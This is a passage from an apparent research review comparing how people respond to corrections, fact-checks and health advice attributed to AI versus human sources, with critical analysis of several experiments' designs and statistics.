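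Ballot and colleagues also counted how many people crossed the midpoint of the scale, from belief to doubt. Under the AI label, 12 percent did, compared with 18 percent under the human label and less than 1 percent in the control group. The difference between the two labels was not significant (p = 0.13), but this is a cruder measure, since it counts a fall from 52 to 48 but not one from 95 to 55. The odds of crossing were 1.6 times as high with the human label, with an interval from 0.9 to 2.9, so the data are compatible with no difference or with a large one.

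| | Boissin and colleagues | Ballot and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| People in the analysis | 955 | 554, including a control group |
| Beliefs | Conspiracy theories of any kind and other unsupported beliefs | Conspiracy theories about COVID-19 |
| Human label | "Expert", not explicitly described as human | Student, journalist or trainee social worker |
| People who doubted the human label | Kept in the main analysis | Excluded |
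| Extra drop in belief under the human label | Not significant, probably under 3.8 points | 5.88 points |

All three teams tested only unwelcome messages, so even if Ballot and colleagues are right that people discount an AI's corrections, we can't tell whether people would discount its agreement just as much.

### The 87 people who saw through the human label

Ballot and colleagues excluded 87 people from the human-label group who had expected to talk to a person but realised or suspected that they were talking to a machine. The sample sizes imply that 182 remained, so roughly a third of the people who would otherwise have qualified were removed. The researchers recruited replacements to reach their target.

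Excluding people who noticed the deception can create a difference between the groups even if the label has no effect. Those people may be more suspicious in general, and so harder to persuade. Equally suspicious people remain in the AI-label group because it involved no deception for them to notice.

Suppose that 32 percent of the AI-label group were suspicious people of this kind and that their belief did not change. For the group's average drop to be 7.1 points, the other 68 percent must have lowered their belief by an average of about 10.4 points. They should be compared with the human-label group, whose average drop was 12.9 points. The gap between the labels would then be 2.5 points, less than half the published figure. It would disappear only if the conversation had made the suspicious people about 5 points more confident in their conspiracy theory. That seems unlikely, so the exclusions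 could account for much of the difference but probably not all of it.

Ballot and colleagues found that the excluded and remaining participants were similar in age, education and initial belief, but differed in gender (p = 0.04). The gap between the labels remained significant both when the researchers adjusted for gender and when they excluded people who had failed an attention check. These checks are reasonable, but none measures how suspicious someone is. Ballot and colleagues acknowledge that they may have kept the people who were easiest for an AI to influence.

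Boissin and colleagues had the opposite problem. In comments at the end, 45 percent of the expert group clearly thought their partner was human, 21 percent suspected an AI, and the rest wrote too little to tell. Keeping everyone in the analysis preserves the random assignment, but it makes a real effect look smaller because some of the expert group thought they were talking to an AI. If a true gap of 5.9 points applied only to the 45 percent who believed their partner was human, the average gap across the whole group would be about 2.6 points, which the experiment could easily have missed.

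The researchers still found no significant difference when they excluded people who had suspected an AI. This makes dilution a less convincing explanation, but the analysis still includes the third whose beliefs about their partner are unknown, and it risks the same bias as the exclusions by Ballot and colleagues. People dropped out more often when they thought they were talking to an expert (47.5 percent, against 42.7 percent for the AI), but the result stayed the same when the researchers assumed that nobody who left had changed their mind.

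### Whether the AI seems biased

After the debate, participants in the COVID-19 experiment rated their partner on several seven-point scales. Those who thought their partner was an AI rated it as less neutral than those who thought it was human (a difference of 0.52 standard deviations), and as more threatening to their freedom to decide (0.26) and to their self-image (0.24). Ratings of how competitive the partner seemed did not differ significantly. People who thought they were talking to an AI also reported slightly more counterarguing, but this difference was not significant (p = 0.06).

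Ballot and colleagues used a mediation analysis to estimate how much of the gap in belief each perception could explain. People rated the human partner 0.68 points more neutral than the AI, and each additional point of perceived neutrality was associated with a final belief 5.65 points lower. Multiplying the two gives an indirect effect of about 3.9 points (95 percent interval 2.1 to 5.9), or roughly two thirds of the gap in belief. The indirect effects through threats to freedom and to self-image were small and not significant.

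The calculation treats perceived neutrality as a cause of belief change, but the researchers measured both after the conversation. Someone who has changed their mind is likely to decide that their partner was fair, and someone who hasn't may call the partner biased. The AI's lower neutrality rating would then be partly a result of its failure to persuade. The difference in ratings may also have arisen because a student or trainee seemed unusually neutral, not because the AI seemed unusually biased.

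DiGiuseppe and Robison (2026), in *Perceived political bias in large language models reduces persuasive abilities*, avoided the timing problem by changing how neutral participants thought the AI was before they talked to it. Their 2,144 American participants each held a belief about economics that most academic economists reject, for example about the benefits of rent control. Before ChatGPT tried to correct that belief, some participants read that ChatGPT's training data favoured sources from the political party they opposed. The strongest version of the warning added a picture of OpenAI's head, Sam Altman, with a politician from that party.

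Without a warning, agreement with the misconception fell by 1.20 points on a scale from 0 to 4. With the strongest warning, it fell by 0.86 points, which is 28 percent less (95 percent interval 16 to 40). People who read this warning wrote more and argued back more, but there was little evidence that they became more dismissive. So people discount an AI's correction when they think the AI is biased against them, but the correction still has most of its effect.

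This makes the explanation based on neutrality more plausible but doesn't confirm it. A warning about partisan training data is much more specific than the word "AI". DiGiuseppe and Robison did not give anyone a similar warning about a human expert, and such a warning might have reduced persuasion just as much.

### Why the results might conflict

Ballot and colleagues suggest that people are more wary of AI when the subject is their health. Boissin and colleagues let participants choose any conspiracy theory, and many popular ones are about distant events. Some other results fit this idea. In *How corrective messages persuade in AI era*, short health corrections worked slightly better under the name of a government health authority than under a chatbot's. In *Can ChatGPT Change Your Mind?*, Goel (2025) reports that conversations in her study shifted most false beliefs, but not Republicans'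 false beliefs about the safety of COVID-19 vaccines. But the conversations also failed to shift Republicans' beliefs about the causes of climate change, so the obstacle may have been politics rather than health.

The AI's effect in the COVID-19 experiment was fairly small, but that is weak evidence that health is a special problem for AI. Costello, Rabb and colleagues (2026), in *Reducing belief in conspiracy theories as they unfold using large language models*, tested dialogues in the days after the 2024 attempt to assassinate Donald Trump and the 2025 assassination of Charlie Kirk. Belief fell by about 7 points more than in the control groups, almost the same as under the AI label in the COVID-19 study. Some topics may be harder to debunk, whoever does it. To show that the gap between AI and human corrections is wider for health, an experiment would need to vary both the topic and the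 label.

A second possibility is that people had become more suspicious of chatbots by the time of the COVID-19 experiment. This is hard to reconcile with Zehnle, Hildebrand and Valenzuela's finding that aversion to AI has declined. The second *Just the Facts* experiment also reduced belief more than the first, even though participants knew they were talking to an AI. However, it used a newer model, which could have made up for lower trust with better arguments.

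Students and trainees had a clear advantage over an AI, but the "expert" in Boissin and colleagues' study did not, even though expertise should make a source more persuasive, as it did in Goel's study. The backstories might explain this. In one, journalists were being trained to discuss complicated topics, which gave the journalist an innocent reason to disagree. People may be more likely to suspect manipulation when an AI argues without such a reason.

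The tone of the messages could also matter. Rewording the LLM's replies to sound human made them less polite, and people may be put off by bluntness from a chatbot but accept it from a person. Ballot and colleagues doubt this because Boissin and colleagues found that the effect of the label did not depend on writing style. But that test was much less precise than the main comparison. Its margin of error was probably close to 5 points, so it could have missed an effect large enough to matter here.

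Chance could account for part of the conflict. On the rough figures above, the label gaps in the two experiments differ by at least 4.5 points, with a standard error of about 2.1. If the true gap were the same in both, a difference that large would occur about 3 percent of the time. Restricting the comparison to conspiracy theories makes the estimates less precise, and the difference could then easily be due to chance.

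The simplest explanation for the difference between the two results may be how each experiment treated people who saw through the deception. Excluding them probably made the gap look too large in the COVID-19 experiment, and including them made any gap look too small in the other. Both results would be unsurprising if people lower their belief by about 3 points more when they think they are talking to a human than when they think they are talking to an AI. That would be a real discount, but a small one compared with the typical drop of 7 to 15 points in these dialogues when people know that an AI is correcting them.

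## Are people more open to opposing political views from an AI than from a person?

People can disagree about gun control even when both sides have their facts right, which isn't true of whether the moon landings happened. A good argument for the other side's policy is still unwelcome, and when a person makes it, people can easily dismiss it because that person probably votes for the other party. An AI doesn't vote, and if people see it as belonging to neither side, they may take an opposing argument more seriously from an AI than from a political opponent.

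### Willingness to listen

*Receptive to AI* (Lu, Tormala and Duhachek, 2025) tested whether people are more open to opposing views from an AI than from a person. In four preregistered source-label experiments, about 2,100 people each read a message that argued against their position.

| Topic | People | AI label | Human label | What people rated |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Universal healthcare | 457 | ChatGPT | Another participant | The source |
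| Universal healthcare | 449 | ChatGPT | An expert on the topic | The source |
| Vaccination | 529 | Bard | A social media influencer | The source, and their own openness |
| Gun control | 665 | PaLM 2 | An advocacy group | Their own openness, and the other side |

In the first experiment, people rated ChatGPT as less biased than another participant (4.14 against 4.64), less intent on persuading them (5.17 against 5.59) and more informative (6.16 against 5.30). When the human was an expert, the gap in informativeness narrowed (6.35 against 5.82). The other two gaps widened because the expert was rated higher than the other participant had been, at 5.06 for bias and 6.54 for intent to persuade, while ChatGPT's scores hardly changed. Participants may have assumed that an expert on healthcare has a position to defend.

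The vaccination and gun control experiments also measured openness, meaning how receptive people felt to the opposing position and whether they intended to share the message. In the vaccination experiment, people also said whether they intended to look for more information. The AI label raised all of these ratings, but they don't measure changes of position. Someone can find an argument for gun control reasonable, share it and still oppose gun control as much as before. Lu and colleagues mention preliminary evidence that the AI label also helps to change attitudes, but their conference paper gives no figures for it. Walsh (2025), in *AI Writes Persuasive Political Messages. Could They Change Your Mind?*, quotes Tormala's description of participants as "more receptive to listening to the opposing position", which fits these measures.

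After reading the message about gun control, participants also rated someone from the other side. They felt warmer towards that person if the message had come from an AI (40.5 on a "feeling thermometer") than if it had come from the advocacy group (36.0). Lu and colleagues describe this as reduced animosity, but they report no control group that read no message. The advocacy group may have annoyed people and lowered their ratings, while the AI had no effect.

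The openness results also depend on which humans the AI was compared with. Influencers and advocacy groups try to persuade people for a living, so an AI could easily seem less pushy, and a friend or neighbour might have done as well as the AI. All four experiments used only opposing messages. People might prefer an AI to an influencer just as much when they agree with the message.

These ratings of bias are the reverse of those in Ballot and colleagues' COVID-19 debates, where the AI seemed less neutral than the supposed humans. However, the AI in those debates argued back for three rounds, while Lu and colleagues' participants read a single message. People may treat one message as information about the other side's case, but suspect a motive when an opponent rebuts everything they say.

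### Whether views move

In *Labeling messages as AI-generated does not reduce their persuasive effects*, Gallegos, Shani and colleagues (2026) asked 1,601 Americans to rate their support for a policy from 0 to 100 before and after reading a message written by an LLM. Some participants were told that the author was "an expert AI model" trained in American policy, others that it was a human policy expert with the same training, and the rest were told nothing about the author. Among participants given the AI label, 94.6 percent believed it, as did 89.3 percent of those given the human label.

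The messages moved people's views by 9.74 points on average. Support rose by 1.04 points less under the AI label than under the human label, but this difference was not significant (p = 0.27). The 95 percent interval runs from 2.89 points less for the AI label to 0.80 points more. This rules out a sizeable AI advantage, but not an AI penalty of nearly a third of the average effect. The labels also made no significant difference to how accurate people thought the message was or whether they intended to share it.

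When Gallegos and colleagues excluded 86 people who did not believe their label, 57 of them from the human-label group, the AI's penalty grew to 1.82 points (p = 0.063). As in the COVID-19 debates, removing people who doubt a human label may leave a group that is easier to persuade, so the full-sample result is probably the better guide. Older people did respond less to the AI than to the human expert, by 3.13 points (0.46 to 5.80).

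Few of these messages would have been unwelcome, since people without a firm view on a policy give up very little by changing their minds. Gallegos and colleagues needed participants who were open to persuasion, so they chose policies that people seldom discuss and that do not divide the parties, such as importing medicines and allowing colleges to pay student athletes.

On more familiar issues, a message can be persuasive on average but have little effect on people who disagree with it. Walsh describes experiments by Robb Willer, who also worked on the labelling study, that tested messages in favour of policies such as gun control and a carbon tax. Messages written by AI and by people were about equally persuasive to participants, who did not know which they were reading. The effects were strongest among people who already supported the policy.

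Lu and colleagues used unwelcome messages but mainly measured openness, while Gallegos and colleagues measured changes of view but avoided unwelcome messages. The results are compatible, because people can judge a source to be fairer without being more persuaded by it. Readers who think an AI is unbiased have one less excuse for rejecting its argument, but they may still find the argument weak or have heard it many times before. Gallegos and colleagues cite earlier research showing that people's ratings of political messages don't necessarily match how much the messages persuade them.

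### Fact-checks that help the other party

Fact-checks can test partisan bias more directly, because researchers can vary which party a correction helps. In an experiment summarised by the Institute for PR, a public relations research body, Myojung Chung and colleagues showed 645 Americans a social media post containing misinformation about Democrats or Republicans. The participants then saw a fact-check correcting the post, labelled as coming from human experts, AI, a crowd of users, or experts and AI together.

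People rated a fact-check as less credible when it cleared the other party of a false accusation. This partisan gap was significantly smaller when the label credited AI or a crowd, but it remained when the label credited human experts, alone or with AI. Involving a human expert may be enough to make people suspect political bias. The institute's summary also lists partly AI-generated fact-checks as reducing the gap, but the paper's abstract reports a reduction only for the AI and crowd labels.

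This design improves on Lu and colleagues' and Gallegos and colleagues' by including both welcome and unwelcome messages under each label. The gap between the two was smaller under the AI label, whereas it would have been larger if people distrusted AI more when its message was unwelcome. But the gap could shrink without unwelcome fact-checks becoming more credible. Suppose people rate a human expert's fact-check 5.5 out of 7 for credibility when it helps their own party and 4.5 when it helps the other. An AI label could halve the gap by raising the 4.5 to 5 or by lowering the 5.5 to 5, and people would be taking unwelcome corrections more seriously only in the first case.

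Chung and colleagues also found that people trusted human experts more than any other source overall. If people also rated human experts' fact-checks as more credible on average, the AI label must have made welcome fact-checks less credible. Otherwise, the average and the gap between welcome and unwelcome fact-checks could not both be smaller. Unwelcome fact-checks could have become more credible, become less credible or stayed the same.

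Moon, Chung and Jones-Jang (2023), in *How Can We Fight Partisan Biases in the COVID-19 Pandemic?*, found that AI labels reduced motivated reasoning about COVID-19 fact-checks as well. The University of Florida, describing a 2025 study by Moon and Lee Ann Kahlor, suggests this may be because people see AI as objective but flawed, which could prompt them to question what they are reading instead of asking whether it suits their side. The university adds that AI fact-checks may reduce partisan bias in how people read information "even if they can't directly change minds".

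### Effects on belief and sharing

Some experiments have found that AI fact-checks change beliefs or behaviour more than human ones. The University of Colorado's *AI fact-checking works, but mostly for progressives* (2026) describes two large online experiments in the United States and Britain. AI fact-checkers generally reduced belief in false news more than human fact-checkers did, but mainly among progressives. Conservatives responded about equally to both, and often gave more weight to the reputation of the outlet that published the story. The experiments ran during the 2020 and 2022 news cycles, before chatbots were in common use.

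Hegemann (2025), in *AI fact-checks may be the best way to reduce Republicans' engagement*, showed Republicans a simulated social media feed and analysed responses from 1,209 of the 1,450 she recruited. The feed contained invented posts endorsing real statements by Donald Trump, most of them false, and participants could react, repost or comment. Some posts carried a fact-check from an AI, independent fact-checkers or other users. The AI fact-checks reduced engagement with false posts the most, while those from independent fact-checkers had no reliable effect.

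These corrections were probably unwelcome to most participants, so the AI's advantage here is more relevant than its advantage on neutral topics. However, the AI was outperforming fact-checkers whom many Republicans already consider biased. Across all the sources, fact-checks lowered engagement with misleading posts by only 1.8 percentage points, from 57.5 percent. Engagement is also a rough guide to belief, since even a comment that criticises the post counts as engagement.

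Hegemann's results may seem to conflict with the Colorado account, in which conservatives responded about equally to AI and human fact-checks. One possible explanation is that people believe a false post just as much as before but are less willing to share it. Another is that attitudes to AI have changed. Hegemann notes that in a 2020 study, AI fact-checks made Republicans more likely to share false information.

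In *Fact-checking information from large language models can decrease headline discernment* (2023), human-written fact-checks helped people tell true headlines from false ones, but those from an LLM did not. However, the fact-checks differed in content, and the LLM wrongly labelled some true headlines as false, so its errors may explain the difference better than the fact that it is an AI.

### Chatbots with a political reputation

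On the social network X, users can ask for a fact-check by tagging a chatbot in a reply. The main one is Grok, built by Elon Musk's company xAI. *@Grok Is This True?* (Renault, Mosleh and Rand, 2026) found that the users who asked Grok were much more likely to be Republicans than Democrats, while the reverse was true of a rival bot, Perplexity. An updated version of the study counts 1,555,275 requests in English to the two bots between February and September 2025, according to *Fact-check?* (Wack and Warren, 2026).

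In Wack and Warren's own sample, from early 2026, Grok gave a clear verdict on 19,042 posts and judged 51.4 percent of them true. Some users tag the bot to mock a post's author and would presumably find "true" unwelcome, while someone asking about a post from their own side would find "false" unwelcome. Renault and colleagues found that users of both parties asked more often about posts by Republicans, which the bots were more likely to rate as inaccurate. Republicans may therefore get more bad news about their own side. But these records do not show whether anyone accepted the verdicts.

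Renault and colleagues ran an experiment with 1,592 Americans. Fact-checks from AI chatbots made people's beliefs more accurate, by about as much as professional fact-checks have in other studies. When people knew that a fact-check came from Grok, their response depended on their party, but this didn't happen when they knew it came from Perplexity. People might therefore see the label "AI" as neutral even if they don't see the name of a particular chatbot that way.

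He, Horne and Nevo (2026), in *On the Effectiveness of Fact Checking Information*, built two chatbots with an obvious political slant. One relied on left-leaning outlets such as the *Guardian* and MSNBC, and the other on right-leaning ones such as Fox News and Breitbart. Across two experiments, 705 Americans rated their trust in political headlines on a five-point scale, questioned a chatbot about each headline and rated it again. When the chatbot correctly called a headline false, trust in the headline fell by an average of 0.78 points in one experiment and 0.85 in the other. The drop did not depend on how far people thought the chatbot's politics were from their own.

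The chatbot's politics mattered only for true headlines that favoured the other side. People's trust in these headlines rose less when they thought the chatbot confirming them was also politically distant. The study by He and colleagues did not include a human fact-checker for comparison. Both chatbots also gave reasons and cited sources, often including professional fact-checkers, which may have reduced the effect of their slant.

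People may also avoid unwelcome fact-checks by choosing who does the checking. When He and colleagues let participants pick a chatbot, 88.8 percent of liberals chose the left-leaning one and 64.2 percent of conservatives chose the right-leaning one.

A slant had more effect when researchers pointed it out. DiGiuseppe and Robison warned some participants that ChatGPT was biased against their party. Among people who had strongly agreed with an economic misconception, 34.4 percent fully reversed their view without a warning, compared with 22.1 percent after the strongest warning. Warned participants were also less willing to let an AI challenge their opinions again. The effect of the warnings did not differ significantly between Democrats and Republicans.

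They also point out that most people who received no warning did not yet have strong opinions about whether LLMs are politically biased. The openness that Lu and colleagues found may therefore depend on people not yet associating AI with a party, and could fade if politicians keep accusing chatbots of bias.

People may doubt an AI's accuracy even when it seems politically neutral. *Prior beliefs & automated fact checking* (Amaddio, Goebel and colleagues, 2026) reports two studies with 1,372 people in total. In the first, participants read a false claim that a fall in gun ownership had brought violent crime in Kentucky to a 50-year low. They then saw a correction from an AI fact-checker that they were told had non-partisan funding. Their existing views on gun control still predicted how much they believed the claim afterwards. In the second study, existing views mattered less when the researchers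 described the AI as 97 percent accurate rather than 67 percent accurate.

Partisan bias could produce this pattern, but so could ordinary reasoning. Suppose one person is 80 percent sure that a claim is true and another only 30 percent sure. A fact-checker that is right 67 percent of the time, whether claims are true or false, rates it false. By Bayes' rule, their confidence should fall to 66 and 17 percent, leaving them almost as far apart as before. If the fact-checker is right 97 percent of the time, their confidence should fall to 11 and 1 percent. People who still believe a claim after a machine with mediocre accuracy rates it false may be giving the machine about as much weight as it deserves. Amaddio and colleagues did not test a human fact-checker with the same stated accuracy, so their results can't show whether people would have given a person more weight.

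## Do corrections about health work as well from an AI?

People with medical questions can often ask a doctor or nurse, while many people regard political experts as partisan. An AI therefore has stronger human competition when it corrects people about health than when it corrects them about politics. But in the COVID-19 debates run by Ballot and colleagues, an AI did worse than even supposed students and trainees. Other health experiments compare AI with sources ranging from anonymous internet users to a patient's own physician.

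### A chatbot and a health authority

In *How corrective messages persuade in AI era* (2026), Jiaxiang Xu and colleagues showed 543 Chinese adults the false claim that pregnant women should avoid the flu vaccine because it could harm them and the fetus. The participants then saw a correction attributed to DeepSeek (a Chinese LLM), China's National Health Commission, or an unspecified online source. On a scale from 1 (totally wrong) to 7 (totally right), they then rated the statement that pregnant women can safely have the vaccine.

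Xu and colleagues also varied how the correction argued. A one-sided correction gave only the evidence that the vaccine is safe, while a two-sided correction first acknowledged common worries about vaccination and then answered them. The average ratings were:

| Stated source | One-sided | Two-sided |
|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek | 5.09 | 5.56 |
| National Health Commission | 5.66 | 5.81 |
| Unspecified | 5.26 | 5.59 |

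People believed the correction more when it came from the health authority than when it came from the chatbot, by 0.41 points (p = 0.004), or about a third of a standard deviation. They also believed it more from the authority than from the unspecified source, by 0.31 points (p = 0.042). The chatbot's average was 0.10 points below the unspecified source's, but not significantly (95 percent interval from 0.37 below to 0.16 above). Naming the authority therefore made the correction more believable, but there is little sign that naming the chatbot made it less believable.

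Comparing an AI with a government agency is different from comparing it with a person. An agency has legal duties and a staff of specialists, and the public can hold it to account. A single doctor's correction might not have worked as well as the agency's, and in a country where people distrust their health agency, the agency's correction might work no better than a chatbot's.

People rated the chatbot as more credible than the unspecified source. According to a mediation analysis by Xu and colleagues, that extra credibility should have raised belief by 0.21 points, but belief was no higher. The authority's credibility should have raised belief by 0.76 points, more than twice the actual increase. As in the COVID-19 debates, people gave these ratings after the message, so the ratings may partly reflect agreement with it.

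Two-sided corrections did better by 0.31 points on average (p = 0.003). They appeared to help the chatbot more (0.47 points) than the authority (0.15), which would mean a chatbot can reduce its disadvantage by acknowledging people's worries first. Xu and colleagues found no significant difference between these two improvements, and conclude that a better argument does not replace institutional credibility. But their experiment was too small to settle this. The improvements differ by 0.32 points, with a margin of error of about 0.5 if the groups were equal in size, so two-sided corrections could have narrowed the gap considerably or not at all.

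Ou, Ho and Wijaya (2025), in *Harnessing AI to Address Misinformation on Cultivated Meat*, found that people considered two-sided corrections more credible when the chatbot seemed to have more expertise. They compared chatbots only with each other, so the result doesn't show whether people would find a chatbot that seems expert as credible as a human expert.

Xu and colleagues did not ask what participants believed beforehand, and every participant read a correction. Their figures therefore show which correction left people with the most accurate beliefs, but not how much any correction changed minds. The figures also don't show how many participants found the correction unwelcome, though with an average rating of 5.5 out of 7, many probably had no objection to it.

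### Bots and strangers on social media

*Parental Perceptions of Dynamic Exchanges of Human Papillomavirus Vaccine Misinformation and Corrections* (Tang, Burston and colleagues, 2025) studied people who were more likely to have doubts. Its participants were 1,576 American parents whose children were not fully vaccinated against human papillomavirus (HPV), which can cause cancer. Some parents saw a simulated Reddit discussion in which a user claimed that HPV vaccines increase the risk of multiple sclerosis and other autoimmune diseases. A reply from either an account called "AI_checker" or another user corrected the claim, and the wording was the same in both cases. A control group saw no discussion.

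On a five-point accuracy scale, parents averaged 3.53 after the bot's correction, 3.34 after the user's and 3.26 in the control group. Only the bot's group scored significantly higher than the control group (p = 0.04). The bot's lead of 0.19 points over the user was not significant (95 percent interval roughly −0.03 to 0.41), so the experiment does not establish that the bot was better. The interval does make a large AI penalty unlikely, at least compared with a stranger who has no stated expertise.

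Only 46 to 60 percent of parents correctly recalled who had made the correction, which would have weakened any effect of the label. The same may have happened in Boissin and colleagues' study when participants doubted the "expert". Tang and colleagues got largely the same results among parents who recalled the source correctly, but those parents may also have read more carefully.

Other versions of the discussion continued after the first correction. A new user replied that even if the vaccine did not cause multiple sclerosis, children who were not having sex had no need of it. This claim went unanswered, or the bot repeated its first correction, or the bot answered the new claim, or another user answered it. Accuracy about the second claim hardly differed:

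| What followed the second false claim | Accuracy about the second claim |
|---|---|
| No correction | 3.60 |
| Bot repeated its first correction | 3.45 |
| Bot answered the new claim | 3.58 |
| User answered the new claim | 3.61 |
| Control group, which saw no discussion | 3.58 |

Tang and colleagues suggest that competing claims may leave people with the views they started with. A simpler explanation is that the second claim did no measurable harm for a correction to undo, since parents who saw it uncorrected were as accurate as parents who had never seen it. The first correction may also have kept some of its effect. Parents who saw a second correction from any source scored between 3.42 and 3.50 on the first claim, above the control group's 3.26, although these differences were not significant (p = 0.11).

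These parents also read a correction addressed to someone else. Those who shared the mistaken belief could change their minds without admitting a mistake to anyone, which may make a correction from any source easier to accept.

In 2025, Tang and several of the same colleagues ran an experiment on false claims about raw milk, questioning participants twice. Xu and colleagues report that corrections answering the false claims reduced misperceptions and changed what people intended to do for at least a week, and that an AI label generally made little difference. The label did weaken messages from an expert organisation that gave people accurate information before they saw the false claim, which researchers call prebunking. People who have already seen a claim can judge a correction by how well it answers that claim, while those who haven't may rely more on who is speaking. If so, an AI label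 should weaken corrections less than prebunking.

In *AI Can Correct but Not Convince*, 996 people watched a TikTok-style video containing health misinformation. Most of them then watched a debunking video with either a human or an AI-generated presenter. Both kinds of presenter reduced belief in the misinformation by about 25 percent compared with no correction, with no significant difference between them. But viewers rated the human presenters as more credible and trustworthy, and were more willing to share their videos. An AI's correction could therefore work on the people who see it but reach fewer people.

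### Smokers who trust the experts more

Messages about the dangers of smoking are more personal, because smokers who accept them must admit that their own habit is harmful. For *Can AI Generate Useful Messages for Smoking Cessation Campaigns?*, Chang, Cai and Zhao (2025) recruited 480 Americans who smoked at least five cigarettes a day. Most read a 500-word message about lesser-known effects of smoking, such as blindness and hip fractures, in either a sombre or a humorous tone. ChatGPT wrote all the messages, but the researchers credited them either to AI or to a coalition of smoking cessation experts and creative writers. A control group read about how tobacco plants grow.

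The smokers rated the experts as more credible than the AI (5.85 versus 5.49 out of 7). However, the label did not significantly change how likely they thought they were to suffer the effects described, or whether they intended to quit. They felt no more pressured by the AI, and they argued back about as much under both labels. If they had used the AI label as an excuse to dismiss the message, they should have argued back more under it.

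The finding about perceived risk is reasonably informative. Based on a rough calculation from the published statistics, the true gap between the labels is probably under 0.5 points on a scale from −5 to 5. For comparison, the sombre messages raised perceived risk by 0.59 points more than the humorous ones. The finding about quitting is much weaker evidence, because the messages did not significantly increase intentions to quit under either label, so there may have been no effect for a label to reduce.

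Other researchers have found that an AI label lowers people's opinion of a health correction. Ji and Zhang (2026), in *Can artificial intelligence debunk health misinformation more effectively than humans?*, report that an "AI-written" label made debunking texts seem less persuasive, even when a person had written them. The effect was weaker when the researchers drew attention to the quality of the argument. Zhang, Fang and Pan (2026), in *Fact-Checking Misinformation in the Age of AI*, asked 480 people about fact-checks on health and social topics. An AI label made people think more about machines as neutral and accurate, but they still rated AI fact-checks lower in quality than human ones. Such ratings may not reflect people's beliefs, since in the experiments with smokers and with video viewers, the ratings favoured humans but the beliefs did not.

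### Advice from a doctor, a nurse or an AI

Medical advice often challenges people less than a correction does. A person who asks how to stop smoking, for example, has already accepted that they should. Experiments on medical advice are therefore better evidence of general trust in AI than of how people respond when it contradicts them.

Reis, Reis and Kunde (2024), in *Influence of believed AI involvement on the perception of digital medical advice*, ran two experiments with 2,280 people in total. Participants read four exchanges in which a patient asked about a medical matter, such as a colonoscopy or reflux disease, and received a reply. Everyone read the same replies, but the researchers attributed them to a physician, an AI, or a physician working with an AI.

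In the first experiment, people rated the AI's advice as less reliable (by 0.28 standard deviations) and less empathetic (0.27), though equally easy to understand. The second experiment, with 1,230 British adults, found the same pattern. This time participants also rated their willingness to follow the advice, which was lower by at least 0.31 standard deviations when an AI had been involved.

In the first experiment, advice from a physician and an AI together seemed no more reliable or empathetic than advice from the AI alone. By contrast, Zhang, Fang and Pan found that people rated fact-checks more highly when humans and AI had worked together. Perhaps people expect a fact-checker to use tools but want a physician's own judgement. The wording may also explain the contrast, since the two studies described the collaboration differently.

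*Trusting Generative AI for Health Advice* (Landrum, Verma and Kehrberg, 2026) came closer to testing unwelcome advice. In the study, 1,502 Americans read advice to fictional patients from a human nurse, an "AI nurse" trained on medical data, or ChatGPT. Some of the advice matched common expectations, such as going straight to an emergency room with chest discomfort, while some was accurate but counterintuitive, such as treating the discomfort as acid reflux because the patient's circumstances made a heart attack unlikely.

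Participants rated the human nurse's advice as more credible than advice from either AI. They also rated intuitive advice as more credible than counterintuitive advice, especially about chest pain, and this difference was about as large as the difference between sources, and sometimes larger. But counterintuitive advice is not always unwelcome. Most people would be glad to hear that their chest pain was only reflux, even if they found it hard to believe.

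The human nurse's advantage also depended on how sceptical readers were of medicine. More sceptical people rated the AI nurse as more competent, and the human nurse as less competent, than other people did. Landrum and colleagues suggest that AI may redistribute trust in health advice instead of simply reducing it. This matters for corrections because doctors may find it hardest to correct people who distrust them. However, ratings of competence don't show whether those people would give up a false belief if an AI corrected them.

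Before chatbots were in common use, Larkin, Drummond and Árvai measured how far people changed a medical decision after receiving advice, in *Paging Dr. JARVIS!*. They asked Americans to imagine having a tumour that might spread or stay harmless. Participants chose between immediate surgery and waiting a year, and stated how confident they were. They then learned what either their physician or a medical AI recommended, and decided again. A parallel experiment used an investment decision, with advice from a financial adviser or a financial AI.

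The researchers converted each choice and its confidence into a number from 0 to 100, which let them calculate the weight of advice:

| Source | Medical decision | Financial decision |
|---|---|---|
| Human expert, recommending action | 0.45 | 0.29 |
| Human expert, recommending waiting | 0.44 | 0.28 |
| AI, recommending action | 0.20 | 0.17 |
| AI, recommending waiting | 0.17 | 0.23 |

People gave more than twice as much weight to their physician as to the medical AI. This gap is much larger than in the misinformation experiments, for several possible reasons. The human was the patient's own physician rather than a stranger. The AI worked without direct human supervision, and participants knew what it recommended but not why. They also had no experience with modern chatbots.

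The financial results help to explain why AI does badly in medicine. People gave the AI's advice about the same weight in both settings, roughly 0.2. The gap between human and AI advice was wider in medicine because people trusted physicians more than financial advisers and listened to them more. On this evidence, AI does worse in medicine because people have someone they trust more, not because they are especially wary of AI when their health is at stake. An AI's disadvantage should then be largest against a trusted doctor and small against a stranger. This fits the HPV experiment, but it fits the COVID-19 debates less well, since the students and trainees who did better than the AI had no medical authority.

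Larkin and colleagues did not separate people whose first choice the adviser supported from people whose first choice the adviser opposed, and only the second group received anything like a correction. If people mostly used the AI's advice to become more confident in what they had already chosen, their response to contradiction would be weaker than the average of 0.2. The same could be true of their response to physicians.

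### From belief to action

A patient may believe a chatbot's answer and still not act on it. In the HPV experiment, the bot's correction improved beliefs about autoimmune disease, but attitudes to the vaccine were almost the same as in the control group (7.59 compared with 7.56 on an 11-point scale). The sombre messages about smoking increased perceived risk but did not significantly increase intentions to quit. Neither result was specific to AI, since the user's correction did not improve attitudes to the vaccine and the experts did not persuade more smokers to plan to quit.

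What people say about following an AI's advice may also be a poor guide to what they do. At the end of their second experiment, Reis and colleagues offered participants a link to the service that had supposedly produced the advice. Participants had said they were less willing to follow the AI, but 18.5 percent saved its link, compared with 19.3 percent for the physician and 22.9 percent for the two together. Neither of the other shares differed significantly from the physician's. But saving a link takes one click, and it shows curiosity about a service more than readiness to change one's diet or have a colonoscopy.

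Chang and colleagues describe a 2023 meta-analysis by Huang and Wang with a similar pattern. It combined 121 experiments on persuasion about health and other subjects, with 53,977 participants. AI and human sources were about equally good at changing perceptions, attitudes and behaviour, but AI was less good at changing what people said they intended to do. This resembles the gap between ratings and behaviour that Gelbrich and colleagues found among customers. When people say they would not follow an AI, they may be partly expressing an opinion about AI.

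The medical experiments had little chance to observe people failing to act on real medical advice. Reis and colleagues and Landrum and colleagues asked about other people's medical questions, and Larkin and colleagues asked about an imaginary tumour. A patient with a real symptom has more at stake, but may also be put off by costs, fear or a long wait for an appointment. To find out whether such patients discount a chatbot's advice, researchers would have to give similar patients the same correct answer, under either a chatbot's or a doctor's name, then check who acted on it.

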